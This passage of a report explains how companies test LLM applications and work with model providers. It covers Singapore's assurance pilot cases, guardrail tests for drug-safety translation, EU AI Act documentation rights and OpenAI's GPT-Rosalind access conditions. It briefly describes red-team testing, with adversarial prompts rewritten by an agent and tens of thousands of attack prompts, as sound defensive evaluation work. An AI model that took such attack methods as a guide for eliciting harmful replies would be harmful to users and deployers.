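Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers treat a new model version like any other software update. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. Separate thresholds matter because a better average can hide a new failure. The drug maker, for example, might block an update if summaries of a fixed set of 300 reports leave out a medicine more than three times.

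Setting the threshold is difficult. A model that leaves out a medicine in exactly 1 per cent of summaries would break this rule about 35 per cent of the time by chance. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. They tried the approach on several Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but with so few runs it could also have been chance.

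The drug maker can delay an update only while the old version remains available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires and advises customers to test a replacement well before then. At six minutes each, one full-time pharmacist could compare about 3,400 summaries with the original reports in 60 days.

Customers of resellers may have less time. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust that period for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The same pharmacist could check about 800 summaries in that time. Companies can also depend on a retiring model through other software. The automation platform Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

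If the provider changes a model already in use, the drug maker has no release to delay. It could run a cheap detection method every day and run its 300 reports again whenever the method detects a change. It should also rerun them on a schedule, since a new filter for medical questions might not affect the model's answer to the prompt "x". If the results are worse, it can switch to another model or have staff write the summaries until it finds the cause.

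The fallback model needs to pass the same tests in advance. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, its customers had no notice period in which to test a replacement.

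## Tests of finished applications

A drug maker that switches to a fallback model has to test its whole application again, because a model that works well in one application may fail in another. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass or fail tests for made-up content depending on how the prompts were structured and what subject they covered. The finding comes from Resaro's work in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore ran from February to May 2025. Resaro sells such tests, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

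### How the pilot's participants designed their tests

The pilot matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 firms that test such applications. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, organised it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Every application had to use a language model and be live or about to go live, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it.

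According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), nine of the pilot's applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how companies test applications but not how often the applications fail.

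Some pairs started with a general list of AI risks and rated each one for the application. PwC and the bank Standard Chartered did this for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, where the bank must follow rules on investment advice. Others started with what worried the deployer most. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, wanted to avoid answers that offended religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. *Measuring What Matters* also recommends that each organisation draw up its own list of risks.

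Inaccurate output was a priority for 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of application-specific rules were each a priority for nine. The pilot was short, so some high-priority risks went untested.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, named by 13 of the 17 pairs. Public benchmarks could test for toxic language but not whether a chatbot correctly answered questions about a company's own documents. Ten pairs simulated unusual situations, nine used data specific to the application, seven tried to provoke failures and five used benchmarks.

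Most pairs used both people and language models to grade the answers. Thirteen pairs used one and 14 used the other, but the report's text and table disagree about which. Experts had to decide what the grades meant. "Faithfulness", for example, can mean that the source supports every statement in a summary, or only that it contradicts none of them. If the drug maker's assistant added that a patient was "otherwise healthy" and the source did not mention this, the summary would be faithful only in the second sense.

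### A drug maker's tool for writing trial reports

MSD, the drug maker known as Merck & Co. in the US and Canada, submitted for testing a tool that drafts clinical study reports, which describe a trial's design and results. The tool combines a language model with fixed rules. Resaro tested whether the paragraphs the model wrote contained false or unsupported statements, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025).

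MSD's controls on data limited the test to one report, from a trial with public data. Resaro could not get the trial protocol and data tables the tool had used, so it reconstructed them from the finished report. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the generated paragraphs with this reconstruction, and people reviewed the passages it flagged.

This method can catch a paragraph that gives the share of patients with headaches as 12 per cent when a table in the same report gives 21 per cent, but not an error that appears in both places. It would also miss a side effect that the tool had left out of the report, because the reconstruction would leave it out too.

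The case study calls the model judge "generally reliable", but this is based on a review of the passages the judge had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not missed errors. Finding missed errors would require reading a sample of the passages the judge had approved.

MSD's staff spent about two weeks obtaining approvals. Resaro then spent a week extracting data and another week running and reviewing the tests. MSD's staff could have used the original protocol and tables to run a better test, but they would have lacked an outsider's independence.

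### A hospital's summaries of medical reports

Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that summarises colonoscopy and laboratory reports and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. It uses a fine-tuned version of Claude. The hospital wanted to use it widely without someone checking every summary, so it needed an automatic score it could trust.

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the model's extracted facts and its recommendations separately. Medical experts had already recorded the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised cases. SoftServe compared eight of the model's extracted facts, such as the number of polyps, with the experts' answers, and then compared the recommendations. Because the medical guideline consists of fixed rules, SoftServe could also write it as an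 ordinary program and check whether each recommendation followed from the facts without needing a language model as a judge.

Some of the recommendations were right even though the facts behind them were wrong. For example, a guideline might call for an early follow-up if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. If a patient has both and the model miscounts the small ones, its recommendation will still be correct. A test of the final answers alone would not reveal this mistake, which could harm a patient who has only small polyps.

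The test took about 30 hours of the two teams' time, and the detailed results are confidential. SoftServe considered 100 cases too few to cover the variety in the hospital's documents. Its program also lacked rules for some unusual cases, so the model was not always wrong when its results differed from the program's.

### Two chatbots for the public

Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, has a chatbot that answers health questions from the public. The application masks personal details and filters out harmful content before sending a question to a closed model. The testing firm AIDX tested the chatbot with about 500 benchmark questions and 700 generated attacks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025). In some tests, an AI agent read each reply and rewrote its next question to try to get a worse reply.

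AIDX scored the answers from 1 to 5. If a user asked how to get drunk quickly and cheaply, a refusal that suggested professional help would score 5, and full instructions would score 1. AIDX warned that even an average of 4.9 could hide critical risks. For example, if 25 out of 1,000 answers scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the average would still be 4.9. Synapxe would learn more from the number of 1s than from the average.

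A chatbot can also fail by refusing too many questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of AskMax, which answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport. The firm Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic to see whether AskMax made things up, used toxic language, or refused questions it had the information to answer. The firm's three automatic judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their decisions matched the airport's criteria.

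A second firm, PRISM Eval, sent AskMax about 27,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The airport had to decide for itself whether the results were good enough, because the industry has no accepted pass mark for public chatbots. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with ordinary language models, but these lack its filters and airport information, so the comparison was of limited use.

### The Starter Kit

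IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced voluntary testing guidelines based on the pilot. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. More than 60 companies commented on it. The current version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026), adds bias in decision-making.

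The Starter Kit advises companies to set a pass mark before they test, so that they cannot lower it to fit the results. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, the application should not fail any test. For other risks, a company can compare the application with its staff, an earlier version or similar products. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and normally requires 95 per cent of answers to be safe. A chatbot could therefore pass with 80 unsafe answers, although a single failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation.

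IMDA also recommends testing individual parts of an application, for instance by switching off one filter and seeing what changes. If a drug maker's assistant refuses to summarise an overdose report, the company could use this method to check whether its own filters caused the refusal, but it could not test the provider's filters this way.

The advice on sample sizes is weaker. The Starter Kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but an application that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of about 6 per cent. The Starter Kit and the pilot's main report both state that roughly 10,000 prompts will detect a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence. The correct number is about 92,000, and a test with 10,000 prompts would miss the failure more than a third of the time.

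Singapore has since proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds partly on the Starter Kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

### Testing the guardrails for side-effect reports

A company also has to test its guardrails. Hakim and colleagues built three guardrails for translating GSK's side-effect reports, but designed only one, the name check, to stop every case that triggered it.

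| Guardrail | What triggers it | What happens next | Can a customer build it around a licensed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | The incoming document differs too much from past reports | The system discards the document or flags it for review | Yes, with a separate model to measure the difference |
| Name check | A drug or side effect appears in only the source or only the output | The case leaves normal processing until software or a person resolves it | Yes |
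| Word check | The model is uncertain about a word | The system flags the word for a reviewer | Only if the provider supplies word probabilities |

The team tested its fine-tuned open model on 210 Japanese reports that a contractor had already translated. Two bilingual drug-safety experts independently reviewed each of the contractor's translations to establish a correct version. Other experts then rated the model's translation against that version and judged whether the model's translation was fit to send to a regulator. If they disagreed, a senior expert decided.

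The tests of the guardrails were smaller. The team tested the name check on drug errors that the experts had marked in a random sample of 20 cases. That is too few to support the claim by Hakim and colleagues that their guardrails make language models safe for high-risk work by eliminating key errors. Even if every case had contained an error and the check had caught them all, it could plausibly miss up to 14 per cent of such errors.

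The team tested the document check on 80 genuine reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. Unsuitable documents would probably be much rarer in practice, which makes false alarms more important. If 10 out of 10,000 documents were unsuitable, a check that caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the genuine reports would flag about 500 genuine reports. The drug maker would lose all of those reports if the system discarded flagged documents automatically.

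The review *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* notes that a model can have high overall accuracy and still handle important events badly when those events are rare.

*The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2025) was published in *Scientific Reports*. Later studies examined models that companies can use without training them. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini could assess if COVID-19 vaccines had caused heart inflammation. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, by Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at GSK, describes using custom prompts to find side effects in published research. These studies cover different tasks,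 so they do not establish how well the three guardrails would work around a licensed model.

### Getting the right answer every time

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tested how consistently 18 models answer correctly on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

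The drop may not be the same size for the drug maker's assistant. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the errors. An assistant that reads only text might do better, but the drug maker would have to run its own reports through the assistant several times to find out.

Suppose the drug maker runs 200 reports through the assistant five times each, and 970 of the 1,000 summaries are correct. If the same six reports fail every time, the assistant is consistently right on 97 per cent of reports. If 30 different reports fail once each, it is consistently right on 85 per cent. A pharmacist can look for something the six reports have in common, such as an unusual table. The scattered failures are harder to explain, but the drug maker could catch many of them by generating each summary twice and having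 someone check any differences.

In the pilot, Standard Chartered measured consistency by calculating how similar the tool's email drafts were for the same input. This is easy to automate, but two almost identical drafts can give different interest rates, or both be wrong. The bank therefore measured false and contradictory statements separately.

IMDA recommends repeating at least part of a test and looking at the worst run as well as the average. A company that cannot repeat the whole test can rerun the prompts that produced borderline answers.

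### Safeguards that may be missing from the API

Test results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Before the US elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

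Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit says it got comparable results on the web version. If so, missing safeguards probably explain little of Claude's error rate.

Anthropic's reply matters to deployers either way, because they use the developer interface. A shampoo maker that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude cannot assume it gets the same protections as users of Claude's website. Strauss and colleagues gave a similar warning about ChatGPT.

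If the shampoo maker's staff asked the public chatbot whether a customer with a rash should keep using a product, a careful answer would not show how their own chatbot would respond. They could send the same 200 questions to both chatbots and read the answers that differ, which would help them decide which safeguards to add.

### What testing costs and who can do it

Most pairs in the pilot needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. Computing cost little compared with this labor.

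| Application | Test material | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| MSD's report-writing tool | One clinical study report | About four weeks, half of it for approvals |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries | About 100 cases | About 30 hours |
| Synapxe's health chatbot | About 500 benchmark questions and 700 attacks | About four weeks, plus $220.80 for computing |
| Changi Airport's chatbot, PRISM Eval's tests only | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week of the developer's time |

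A large drug maker can easily afford to run these tests once. But most of them used only a few hundred cases and covered some of the risks. After a change to the model, the company can rerun automatic tests cheaply, but it needs new answers from experts when it adds a new kind of report or enters a new market.

Experts' time may be the hardest thing to get. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Only four of the 17 pairs listed access to experts as a difficulty, but the AI Verify Foundation found that companies underestimated how much work experts would have to do. SoftServe had trouble getting continued help from busy specialists at the hospital.

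Resaro managed without a full-time clinical expert by consulting the instructions that MSD's tool gives its model. This probably works for spotting statements that the source does not support, but is less likely to work for judging whether a missing detail matters to patients. A good test needs both a testing firm that knows how to attack a chatbot and drug safety officers who know which omissions are dangerous. Some participants wanted an accreditation scheme for testers. This could establish that a firm's methods are sound, but a drug maker would still have to ask whether the firm's staff understand side-effect reports.

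The pilot's participants were probably not typical. They volunteered, and a company that suspected its application was failing would have had little reason to invite an outside tester. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Five of the 17 applications were products for other businesses, so their makers could benefit from showing that they test. The testing firms were also advertising their services. Ordinary deployers may therefore test less, and if even these volunteers struggled to find test data, others probably will too.

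The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, according to the OECD. Its cases include a public chatbot from the Singapore retailer FairPrice Group, listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world*. By 2026 they also covered education and legal services, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The new cases add variety, but they cannot show how well the average application works because companies still choose whether to take part.

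## What providers tell corporate customers and require of them

A drug maker depends on the provider's documents to learn how the provider trained the model behind its assistant and what the provider found when it tested the model for dangerous abilities. It will not learn either by running side-effect reports through the assistant, no matter how many it runs. These documents make up most of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

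### Three documents and what they leave out

A system card is a report that a provider publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, which risks the provider tested for and how the provider addressed them. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. An enterprise agreement is the contract between the provider and the customer. It covers matters such as data, security and price, and is usually confidential.

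*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), OpenAI's announcement about its family of models for life sciences research, gives customers test results of the kind that system cards report. An updated model scored 27.5 per cent on a medicinal chemistry test, compared with 25.1 per cent for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. On a test about laboratory protocols, it scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

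A drug maker can conclude that the specialised model has an advantage, though a small one in chemistry, but it cannot tell how often the model will be wrong about the company's molecules. OpenAI designed both tests and keeps the data for the laboratory test private. This makes it less likely that the model saw the questions during training, but it also prevents customers from repeating the test. The announcement includes no safety test results and covers safety mainly by describing who can have access.

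According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approved staff may use the model for their organisation's internal work but may not offer it to outsiders through a product. A drug maker can therefore use it to review research papers but cannot put it in an app for patients.

According to the same page, data protection depends on the product, the agreement and the settings of the customer's workspace. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not switch on zero data retention. Customers therefore have to read their own contracts rather than assume that being vetted automatically gets them the strictest terms.

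### How much providers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 AI companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. Of its 100 indicators, each for a specific piece of information, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their practices, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, they collected the information themselves with some help from AI agents. They then discussed the scores with companies, which could clarify or add to their disclosures.

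The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, so corporate customers can apparently get more information from providers that depend on them. But a company that wants one of the most capable models will probably have to buy from the middle group.

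The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies. Some of the 2024 scores were also high because companies published new information in their reports that year, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Google's score fell 6 points and Anthropic's 5, far less than the average, while OpenAI's fell 14, Meta's 29 and Mistral's 37. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

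Providers were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Usage figures would help a deployer judge how many other companies rely on the same model and could fail in the same way at once.

The 2025 edition added seven indicators on monitoring after release. They cover rewards for finding flaws, rules for reporting them, legal protection for researchers, security incidents, misuse, cooperation with governments and user feedback. OpenAI disclosed enough about its rewards to get credit, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic also got no credit on the data retention indicator. Its current documentation on the subject is fairly detailed, so some scores may be out of date.

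Most companies published risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a drug maker could not rely on a provider's test results to meet the EU's draft Annex 22.

The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points for describing weak safeguards. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google after the team finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

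### Research on models in use

Published research could fill some of the gaps in system cards, but AI companies publish little about high-stakes uses. After adjusting for co-authors from elsewhere, Strauss and colleagues counted about 67 papers on such deployment issues among 1,527 company papers on generative AI, or 4 per cent. About 24 of the 67 concerned accuracy, including hallucinations, and nine concerned medicine, compared with about 53 papers on medicine from university researchers.

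Only four papers in the collection were about moderation and filtering, which deployers often have to build themselves. Strauss and colleagues also point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered users of Anthropic's app but not businesses that used its API. A drug maker could not use such a study to learn how other companies' assistants fail.

These counts are probably too low. The medical keywords, for example, included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper about side-effect reports. The data also ends in March 2025. Providers may also do research they never publish, though that helps a customer only if the provider shares it.

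### What EU law entitles a customer to

Under *Article 53*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build AI systems on them documentation with enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. An annex to the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XII* (2024), lists the minimum contents. These include the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can be part of, the usage policies, the release date and how the model interacts with other software, all of which a provider can supply without revealing any weights.

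The Act calls the recipients "downstream providers". A drug maker would probably count as one for an assistant it built itself, but not for finished software it bought. In that case, the software supplier is entitled to the documentation, and the drug maker has to ask the supplier for it.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's architecture, training, intended uses, limitations and licensing, according to DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*. Providers that sign the code must publish contact details for requests. They have up to 14 days to answer a downstream provider, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. They can withhold confidential information.

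The drug maker might use this to ask whether the provider knows of any weaknesses in how the model handles Japanese medical text. With a useful answer, the company would know where to test more. But the provider could well consider it sufficient to say that "limitations may vary by language," which the company would already know.

A company that fine-tunes a model can become a model provider itself under the Act. The code limits that company's documentation commitments to the changes it made, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. For instance, the drug maker would have to describe its own training examples but not OpenAI's.

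### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Enforcement begins in 2027 for models already on the market in mid-2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, but this delay matters little to companies that use the newest models.

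The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked providers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention the documentation that customers receive.

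By November, the Commission had requested more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding rules rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify it. That capacity is small so far. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

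Customers can also complain to the European Commission. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that a company must identify itself, show that it is a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission treats complaints as confidential.

If a provider ignores a request for documentation, the drug maker can prove it with a few emails. It would be much harder to prove that the provider left a known weakness out of the form, because the drug maker cannot inspect the model or the provider's records. The drug maker could submit its own test results, but these might show only that the weakness exists, not that the provider knew about it. The Commission is better placed to find out what the provider knew, since it can demand internal documents and evaluate the model.

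### What OpenAI requires of GPT-Rosalind's users

Providers also ask customers for information. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 through a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted organisations a model that OpenAI withholds from others. It admitted only US companies at first, later opened the programme to other countries, and ended the research preview on 11 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug makers Amgen and Moderna as customers, and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk joined when the programme expanded worldwide.

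OpenAI's application form for the preview, *Request access*, sets out the conditions. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have a named person accountable for safety and oversight, controls on misuse and insider risks, and a process for reporting misconduct. It may give access only to people with an approved need, and must withdraw that access promptly when the need ends. OpenAI repeated the main principles when it expanded the programme worldwide.

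OpenAI checks some of these conditions more closely than others.

| Condition | How OpenAI checks or enforces it |
|---|---|
| Applicant's identity | Government ID check |
| Organisation's identity | Verification and basic business information |
| Legitimate research | OpenAI's staff review the applicant's description |
| Named person accountable for safety | Applicant's word |
| Controls on insiders and misuse, and misconduct reporting | Applicant's word |
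| Access for approved staff only | Customer's administrators choose who can use the model |
| No use in products for outsiders | Customer accepts this as a condition |

The applicant certifies that the information on the form is accurate "to the best of my knowledge and belief". OpenAI's staff review each application and may ask for more information, but OpenAI does not mention inspecting a customer's controls. It also does not say how senior the accountable person must be or whether that person can stop a project, so a company could meet the condition by naming someone with no time or authority for the job.

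The software enforces restricted access only if administrators set it up correctly. OpenAI tells enterprise customers to switch the model off for ordinary users and on for an approved group, but a user who belongs to several groups gets access if any one of them allows it. A chemist who moves to marketing could keep using the model through an old project group that nobody checked.

OpenAI now offers two levels of access. "Research" includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and is for frontier biology. "Discovery" is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and uses an older model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. A Discovery customer needs a further review to get Research access.

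These conditions mostly address misuse. They could make it harder for an employee to get help with a toxin, or for an intruder to take over a scientist's account. They do little about wrong answers. A drug maker could satisfy every condition without testing whether the model misreads its genetic data, although such errors are probably more common than misuse in drug discovery.

Anthropic has also limited a model to selected organisations. In April 2026 it gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which has unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure their software. For biology, when it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead relied on classifiers that redirected requests regardless of who sent them. OpenAI's approach is more useful to a drug maker whose legitimate work looks dangerous to a filter, but it depends more on the customer's honesty and competence.

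### Good practice or shifted responsibility

Such conditions could help a company's safety staff win support, much as customer requests did in studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. A drug maker's security team that has spent years asking for better controls on insiders can now tell the head of research that access to GPT-Rosalind depends on those controls. The effect may be greater at small biotechnology companies, since large drug makers probably had most of these controls already.

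Providers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the most serious risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's conditions for customers require a named person but not these resources. Requiring both would do more to build safety capacity.

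The objection is that a provider can use these conditions to pass responsibility to people who cannot inspect the model. If an employee misused GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI could point to the customer's certificate, even though the accountable person might have had no way of knowing what the model could do. The public also bears part of the risk if OpenAI gives a customer fewer restrictions because of controls that exist only on a form.

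The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* assigns each task to whoever has the information or ability to do it. Only the drug maker knows which employees have left or changed jobs, so it should control who has access. OpenAI is much better placed to measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon. By this standard, most of OpenAI's conditions are reasonable, because they concern the customer's own staff and accounts. They would become unreasonable if OpenAI relied on them instead of doing its own tests.

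It is unknown how much the conditions change customers' practices. OpenAI has named customers, including Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk, but its announcements do not include how many applicants it turned down, how many approvals it withdrew or what controls, if any, customers introduced to qualify.

OpenAI could also give customers more safety information in return. The profile recommends that developers tell downstream companies about the risks they have identified, and accepts that some security details are too sensitive to publish. OpenAI could reasonably share some of those details with a vetted customer's named safety officer. Its form and help page do not offer that officer any safety information about the model beyond what OpenAI publishes, so a drug maker could ask for more before signing.

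## How findings travel back to model providers

Customers also learn things about a model that its provider doesn't know. Suppose a pharmacist checking the side-effect assistant notices that it often leaves out the second of two medicines with similar names. The drug maker can add a check to its application, but only the provider can change the model. Other drug makers that use the same model may have the same problem without knowing it.

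A provider that collects reports from many customers can find faults too rare for any one of them to notice. Suppose the old version of a model made a particular error in one summary per 1,000, and the new version makes it twice as often. A company that checks 1,000 summaries from the new version would expect to find two errors. But it would have found two or more about a quarter of the time with the old version, so it has no reason for alarm. If 50 such companies sent the provider their counts, the provider would see about 100 errors where it expected 50, which is far too many to be chance. For this to work, companies would have to report their counts even in months when they noticed nothing unusual.

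### Working out whether the model is at fault

Before it contacts the provider, the drug maker needs to know whether the fault is in the model or in its own application. It can run the same 200 reports several times and change one thing each time. The results might look like this:

| What the drug maker runs | Summaries that leave out the second medicine |
|---|---|
| The application as it is | 12 of 200 |
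| The application without its 100-word limit | 11 of 200 |
| The model alone, with the report and a one-line instruction | 13 of 200 |
| The application with a different model | 1 of 200 |

The fault probably lies in the model, because it remains without the word limit and without the rest of the application, and almost disappears with another model. If removing the word limit had cut the errors to one, the fault would probably have been the drug maker's own.

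Real results will often be less clear, because one model may cope with a badly written prompt that confuses another. Each side can then reasonably blame the other. Pratt and Tanjaya warn in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that "finger-pointing" is common when nobody has agreed who is responsible for what. They wrote the report for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large AI companies founded.

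The provider also needs to be able to reproduce the fault. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the customer accessed it and, because laws differ between countries, where the customer is. Most of the reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to an open-ended text box.

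The drug maker should report more than the model name "Claude Fable 5", because Anthropic's classifiers might have sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, and the request might have gone through a cloud host. The drug maker should also state how often the fault occurs, since an engineer who tries the request only once may get a correct summary and close the case.

### Where the drug maker can send its finding

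The drug maker could use several routes, and its contract may add to what each normally offers.

| Route | Who receives the finding | What it needs | What the provider owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket or account manager | The provider's support or sales staff | An example that the provider can reproduce | What the contract promises, often a response time rather than a fix |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability form | The provider's security staff, often through a platform such as HackerOne | A flaw within the programme's scope and steps to reproduce it | What the programme's rules promise |
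| Early-access testing | The team preparing the model | Test results on an unreleased version | Usually nothing, unless agreed |
| Shared test set | The provider's testing staff | Cases with correct answers and no patient data | Nothing, unless agreed |
| Customer council | Managers at the provider | A problem that several customers share | Nothing, unless agreed |
| Industry group | Other companies, which may approach the provider together | A description without confidential details | Nothing |
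| Public incident database | The database's editors | An account of what happened | Nothing |

A support ticket is the obvious first step, because the provider already knows the customer and can look up its settings. But the first person to read the ticket may not be able to judge whether the model has a fault. An account manager can push for an answer, especially for a large customer, but their motive is mainly commercial.

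Bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, suit attacks better than ordinary mistakes. Longpre and colleagues classify Anthropic's form on HackerOne, Google's AI form and OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd as channels for vulnerabilities, security specialists' term for weaknesses that could lead to an incident. OpenAI's separate form for reporting content covers safety incidents. If a model omits a medicine without anyone attacking it, the error does not fit neatly into any of these channels.

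The right form can also be hard to find. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about existing reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A pharmacist is even less likely to know about them. The forms also range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of AI incidents and attacks.

Early-access testing is the best time to report findings, because the provider can still change the model before launch. For example, the research preview of GPT-Rosalind let drug makers try the model while OpenAI was still developing it. A customer that wants to help improve a model through such a preview should agree with the provider beforehand on who will read its test results.

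A shared test set can stay useful after the provider has fixed the original fault. If the drug maker gives the provider 300 invented reports with correct summaries, the provider can run them on every new version. But if the provider trains on them, a good score will no longer show that the model can handle new reports. For the same reason, the EU's draft Annex 22 would not accept reports used in training as test data. The drug maker could therefore share half of its cases and keep the other half private.

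Customer councils and industry groups are better at showing that a problem is common than at helping an engineer reproduce it. If ten consumer goods companies told a provider that its model invents ingredients, the provider would probably take this more seriously than one complaint. But each company would still have to supply its own examples, and they would need legal advice about what competitors may share.

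Public databases can warn other companies, but the provider may never see the entry. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that four, including the AI Incident Database, do not coordinate with other organisations after they receive a report. Stanford HAI reports that documented AI incidents are increasing. This could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more people recording failures.

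### What prevents companies from reporting

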